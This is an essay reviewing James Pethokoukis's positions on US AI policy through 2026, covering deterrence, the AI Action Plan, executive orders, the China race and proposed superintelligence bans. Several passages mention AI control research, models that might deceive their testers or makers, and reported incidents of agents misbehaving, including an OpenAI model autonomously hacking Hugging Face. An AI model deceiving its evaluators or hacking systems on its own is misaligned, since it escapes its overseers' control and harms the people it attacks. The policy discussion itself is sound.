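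In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that advanced AI could upset the balance of power between states and help terrorists hack computers or make viruses. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Their strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness (TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Competitiveness includes making more chips at home, which the Trump administration already wanted. Nonproliferation means keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, partly by controlling who gets advanced chips.

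The new idea is the deterrence part, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to build an AI that would let it dominate everyone else, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps with a cyberattack on the training run or, at worst, a strike on the data center. Each country knows that the others would do this, so none has much reason to try.

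Under nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates for an attack it knows has happened, whereas a country that sabotages an AI project has to act on a guess about what the project will become. Suppose one large training run in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence service judges 90 percent of all runs correctly. Out of 100 runs, it would flag 4.5 of the five real bids and 9.5 of the 95 ordinary runs, so about two thirds of the flagged projects would be harmless. Each act of sabotage could start a war.

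Pethokoukis's May essay helps explain why the guesses might be bad. It draws on James Schlesinger, a Cold War strategist at RAND who criticized American analysts for assuming that Soviet planners thought as they did. The Americans expected the Soviet Union to be far ahead in long-range bombers and missiles. But Soviet planners, who remembered the German invasion of 1941, had built few of them and preferred shorter-range weapons for a war in Europe. If analysts could misjudge a rival's missile program that badly, they could easily misjudge a training run, which from outside looks like any other use of a data center. So a country that relied on this kind of deterrence would also need the talks he had asked for, or some way to inspect the other side's projects.

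He wrote much less about his second source, a study from RAND, a research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy. He didn't name the study, but he reported that RAND's researchers want monitoring regimes in place for frontier models before the models "one day spiral out of control." Such monitoring would generally cover much of what companies had to report under section 4.2 of the Biden order, and whether anything had gone wrong.

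### Does the text support his objection?

He is right that the plan doesn't directly address AGI or superintelligence, but it contains more safety work than his review suggests. It has a section on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The section starts from the fact that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output." The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency would lead a program on interpretability, on making models resistant to attack, and on AI control, which aims to stop a model from doing damage even if it tries to. These are problems people would want to solve before building something smarter than themselves. In May Pethokoukis had asked for public funding for this kind of research, but in July he didn't mention that the plan recommended it.

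The plan's stated reason for the research is narrower than his, however. Unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake," so the government needs to understand them better. Either reason could lead to the same experiments, but an official who wants a reliable military system would probably stop funding them once the system seemed reliable. Someone worried about superintelligence would still want to know whether it seemed reliable only because it was deceiving its testers.

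The plan also recommends a lot of testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would help agencies evaluate AI systems and hold meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to compare methods. According to Lawfare, it would also test models for national security risks, including whether they could help someone develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and would recruit experts to do this. Pethokoukis understated this part of the plan when he wrote that it "nods at" evaluation and national security.

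On biosecurity, the plan is arguably stricter than the Biden order. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, and the government would enforce this rather than take suppliers at their word. The plan also recommends exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips to keep them out of hostile countries, which is a version of the compute controls in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

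Part of his objection still stands, and it is serious. The plan would pay for tests, but it doesn't set out what happens when a model fails one. It has no threshold above which a developer must report, and it doesn't replace the reporting duty Trump revoked in January. The Commerce Department would evaluate the most capable American models in partnership with their developers, so a company that expected a bad result could decline to take part. This is a poor arrangement for a model that might deceive its own makers, because the company would have the strongest reason to keep quiet about the problem when the government most needed to know. It may be tolerable when the worst outcome is an unreliable chatbot.

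The plan also conflicts with *Superintelligence Strategy* in a way Pethokoukis didn't discuss. He asked what "the Trump version" of such ideas would be, as if the White House could add them to its existing policies. But the plan's stated aim, quoted in Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." By the reasoning of Hendrycks and colleagues, a country that seems about to achieve that with superintelligence invites sabotage. The administration could keep its chip factories and export controls under their strategy, but it would have a harder time explaining to China why it shouldn't fear an American lead in superintelligence.

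### Kinder and harsher readings

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe liked the plan more than Pethokoukis did. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Zvi Mowshowitz tried to ignore the rhetoric and focus on the proposals, which he found "far superior." The plan was much better than he had expected, though some ambiguous wording concerned him. Lawfare's commentary reports that the safety community generally applauded the plan.

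Although Pethokoukis advocates faster AI, he complained more about superintelligence than people who focus almost entirely on it. Part of the reason is probably that, after the revocation and Vance's speech, they had reason to expect nothing on safety, so a government program on AI control was good news. Pethokoukis asked whether the plan was adequate for the technology he thought might be coming, which is a harder test.

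American Compass, a conservative think tank that is friendlier to industrial policy than Pethokoukis is, called the plan impressive but also argued that it "will need more depth if it is going to work." That criticism applies to what he praised in the plan as well as to what he found missing. Someone still has to fund the automated laboratories the plan recommends, staff them and connect them to the grid.

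The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) identified six areas in which the plan would increase oversight or reduce risk, including interpretability and control. But ARI warned that the plan's funding limits on states could alienate Republicans who value state autonomy, and that its rule on "objective" models could alienate Democrats worried about misinformation and bias. This should matter to Pethokoukis because the federal override he wants would require a law, which Congress is unlikely to pass without votes from both groups.

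## How has he responded as safety returned to federal policy in 2026?

The AI Action Plan recommended testing frontier models but gave the government no way to require it. On 6 April 2026, Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. That "freaked out a lot of people in the administration," according to Ryan Fedasiuk, an AEI colleague whom Pethokoukis interviewed for Faster, Please! in August. By May the White House was preparing an executive order on AI safety.

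### From the June order to the Accord

According to Hendrix (2026), in *A Big AI Week in Washington*, Trump seemed ready to sign a draft order in late May and had invited top AI executives to the Oval Office. He then dropped the draft, saying it could hurt American competitiveness, but signed an order on 2 June. Axios (2026) described the signed order as narrower than the rejected draft, whereas Hendrix thought the two were very similar.

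The order sets up a voluntary federal review of advanced models. Its section 3(c) rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting," but also provides for a government benchmark to determine when a model has become dangerous. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this a sturdier foundation than the Biden order. The benchmark does fix one weakness of the Biden order, which relied on computing power, only a rough guide to what a model can do. But a company can still decline the review. The free-market group Taxpayers Protection Alliance, in *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026), noted that the order stops short of the approval the Food and Drug Administration requires for new drugs.

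Pethokoukis came closest to judging the order later in June, in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #37*, which listed it among a series of government interventions in the AI industry. By then the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had withdrawn both within 90 minutes of hearing from officials. He wrote that supporters of light-touch regulation had spent three years betting that Washington would mostly agree with them, and that this bet "now looks shaky." He no longer saw an "FDA for AI," with licenses for frontier models, as far-fetched.

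Section 3(c) doesn't seem to have reassured Pethokoukis much, with some reason, since a president who gives up licensing in one order can still use export controls to much the same effect. But the episode also supports the case for clearer rules. A company can prepare for a published benchmark, but by Pethokoukis's account Anthropic got no explanation and had an hour and a half to comply. He also reported analysts' fears that the ban would hurt defenders of computer systems more than attackers and push customers towards Chinese models that nobody can switch off. When the administration lifted part of the ban, he listed the news under "Up Wing Things" in *FP! Week In Review #38*, published in Faster, Please!

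In the August interview, he asked whether Washington might come to treat AI too much as a security issue and slow its adoption by restricting models. He said he might not have asked this four months earlier. Fedasiuk shared the worry. Officials hadn't published their framework for vetting models, so outsiders couldn't tell what was in it or how voluntary it was.

On 29 September Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, and technology executives signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Its commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for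 internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards apply.

Pethokoukis doesn't seem to have published a freely available verdict on the Accord. He also doesn't seem to have published one in 2026 on the federal limits on state AI laws that he had asked for in 2025. In July, however, he attacked New York State's year-long moratorium on very large new data centers. He wrote in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* that slower and costlier construction would delight Chinese AI firms and the Chinese Communist Party.

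### Would safety rules hand the lead to China?

He had made the same argument while waiting for the June order. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026), published on 20 May, he returned to the thought experiment from his interview with Thierer, in which a Chinese company unveils the first powerful language model in late 2022. This time he included "a mysterious startup called DeepSeek" among the possible companies. He joked that Americans would have social media to show for their efforts while China had "humanity's last invention." He said the scenario often came to mind when he thought about rules for frontier models or for AI's possible downsides.

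On 15 September he published *Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad*. Many people who want safety rules would agree with that title, but the argument also depends on a second premise, that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. The thought experiment can't establish that premise, because it shows how alarming it would be to fall behind but not how much any particular rule would slow an American company.

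In late 2025, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, tried to estimate how much safety rules would reduce America's AI lead over China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, puts American computing power at about ten times China's, a lead of one to two years. The main safety bills he discusses would require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could cause mass casualties and report bad results. He guesses that such tests would cost about $25 million for a company that spends at least $25 billion on training its next model, or a tenth of a percent of that spending. People who work at AI laboratories told him that 1 percent was more realistic once he counted delay and complexity. He adds another 1 percent for rules that advocates might want next, such as outside audits,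 and finds that the advantage would shrink from 10 times to about 9.8.

If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years and each doubling is worth the same amount of time, rules that cost 2 percent would shorten the American lead by only three to six days. Selling advanced chips to China would matter far more. Alexander cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a deal under discussion would reduce the American advantage to about twofold. By the same conversion, that would eliminate roughly 70 percent of the lead.

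His estimate of the lead looks more doubtful now. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which Pethokoukis judged about as good as a model that was Anthropic's flagship until June. If the gap is that small, a two-month government review before each release could use up much of the American lead in products, even if developers kept training their next models during the review. This is the best version of the China argument, but it is an argument against compulsory review, which neither the June order nor the bills Alexander discussed would impose.

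Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* supports a rumored plan that would reduce even this drawback. American models no more capable than the best open Chinese ones would get to market quickly, so a review could delay only models that were already ahead. According to the article, Moonshot also almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on American chips and probably copied some of its abilities from American models. If so, better enforcement of chip controls would protect the American lead without loosening any safety rule.

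Other critics reject the idea of a race. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that it isn't a race and isn't worth running. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* suggests that the idea may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities. Pethokoukis asked Fedasiuk whether the competition had a finish line. Fedasiuk divided it into building the best models, getting businesses to use them, selling AI abroad, and making society resilient to the disruption. China loses nothing if Americans become more resilient, and safety rules might help them do so. But Fedasiuk could also imagine a real race at the frontier, in which whoever got to superintelligence first would have a massive advantage.

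### A slowdown or a ban

That possibility could also give both countries a reason to slow down together. In July 2026, *AI 2040*, a sequel to *AI 2027*, proposed that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown." Superintelligence would then take perhaps a decade to develop rather than a year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Governments would have more time to deal with the risk of losing control of AI, with mass unemployment, and with the concentration of power in a few companies and countries.

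Pethokoukis sees this as basically a repeat of the early 2023 call for a pause. He accepts that superintelligence could come "sooner rather than later," and he wants people to think hard now about what it would do to the economy and national security. But he doesn't accept the scenario's economics. In it, the American economy grows by 50 percent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent. Five years at 100 percent would make the economy 32 times as large. He is certain that the public would revolt long before that, and points out that Rhode Island has just regulated self-checkout machines to protect jobs.

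He is probably right about the growth figures. But he also suggests that one absurd premise may discredit the entire scenario, much as a jury may disregard a witness who has lied once. That conclusion is hasty, because the proposed deal is meant to keep people in control of AI, and they could lose control even in an economy growing at 5 percent a year. A better objection is that the two governments might never agree or might cheat. He came closer to making it in August, when he doubted in *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026) that governments would do much to delay AI, let alone create a global regime. This was partly because of competition with China and partly because he thought the Trump administration incapable of a major governance effort.

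Pethokoukis was less sure of this than he had been. More than a thousand people in the AI industry had signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier." He wondered whether such letters, executives' warnings, the backlash against data centers and a hacking incident at OpenAI might together produce a slowdown after all. He noted that forecasters on the prediction sites Metaculus and Kalshi kept pushing back their dates for AGI despite rapid progress, and speculated that they might already be expecting a slowdown.

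In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), Pethokoukis described calls for such a ban as inevitable because people across the political spectrum dislike the risk and disruption of technology-driven capitalism. This explains some supporters' motives, but a person can be comfortable with layoffs and bankruptcies and still oppose building AI that nobody can control.

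He wrote at more length about the bill's cultural background in *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (2026), published on 6 October. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, people destroy all thinking machines and ban new ones. Pethokoukis sees the Sanders–Casar bill as that ban turned into legislation, and he finds it more worrying that a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used an alias taken from the books. The alleged attack doesn't tell us whether the bill is a good idea. He prefers Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, in which a civilization goes through crises that look fatal, but the greater threat is that frightened people will make rash mistakes. He thinks slow growth has put Americans in a similar position, because when the economy barely grows, they start to believe that someone else's gain must be their loss.

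In the same essay he writes that advanced AI can speed up the economy even without progress towards superhuman intelligence. That weakens the growth argument against a narrow ban, since Americans could have many of the benefits without superintelligence. But the bill would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). His growth standard gives him a much better case against those parts.

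### Is the danger science fiction?

According to the October essay's subtitle, "AI doomers borrowed their script" from *Dune*. Thierer had made a similar complaint in 2023, when there was less evidence against it. Fedasiuk told Pethokoukis that by the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

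Some of the people building these systems are frightened too. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. The worry extends beyond companies. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

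These numbers are opinions that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions. The incidents are better evidence, but they show only that AI agents sometimes do harmful things their developers didn't intend, not that they could take over the world. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment had been low as of July. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of their safeguards or training. Pethokoukis expects much more capable models soon, so that reason may not hold for long.

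### The growth that hasn't arrived

The case for pressing ahead depends on AI making people richer, and he has been cautious about that in his recent posts. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Real-World Frictions* (2026), published on 30 September, he wrote that AI might well have a major economic impact beyond the current wave of investment, but that "patience continues to be required." He published *The AI Productivity Paradox Continues* on 12 November. A week later, in *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI* (2026), he wrote that companies were still trying to make AI "operationally productive" even as it kept improving. He regards this as a familiar pattern in economic history and still considers AI a powerful general-purpose technology.

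He may well be right about that, since businesses often have to reorganize before a new technology pays off. But if businesses are the bottleneck, a short delay to the newest model costs little. Suppose the model would eventually raise incomes by 10 percent, and a safety review delays it by three months. Even if everyone would otherwise have benefited from the first day, people lose 2.5 percent of one year's income, or about nine days' worth. They lose less if their employers haven't yet worked out how to use the previous model.

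Rules about how businesses use AI, however, can slow adoption, which Pethokoukis says is already slow. Alexander cites a 2024 Colorado law that requires institutions that make decisions with AI to assess it for discrimination every year. A small company might decide that AI isn't worth the paperwork. Alexander supports safety rules for frontier models, but thinks laws like Colorado's are more likely to help China, which hopes to win by using AI in factories, schools and drones.

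A review of frontier models would do more harm if it delayed one that could speed up research, as Pethokoukis hopes AI will, because it would also delay any discoveries scientists might make with that model.
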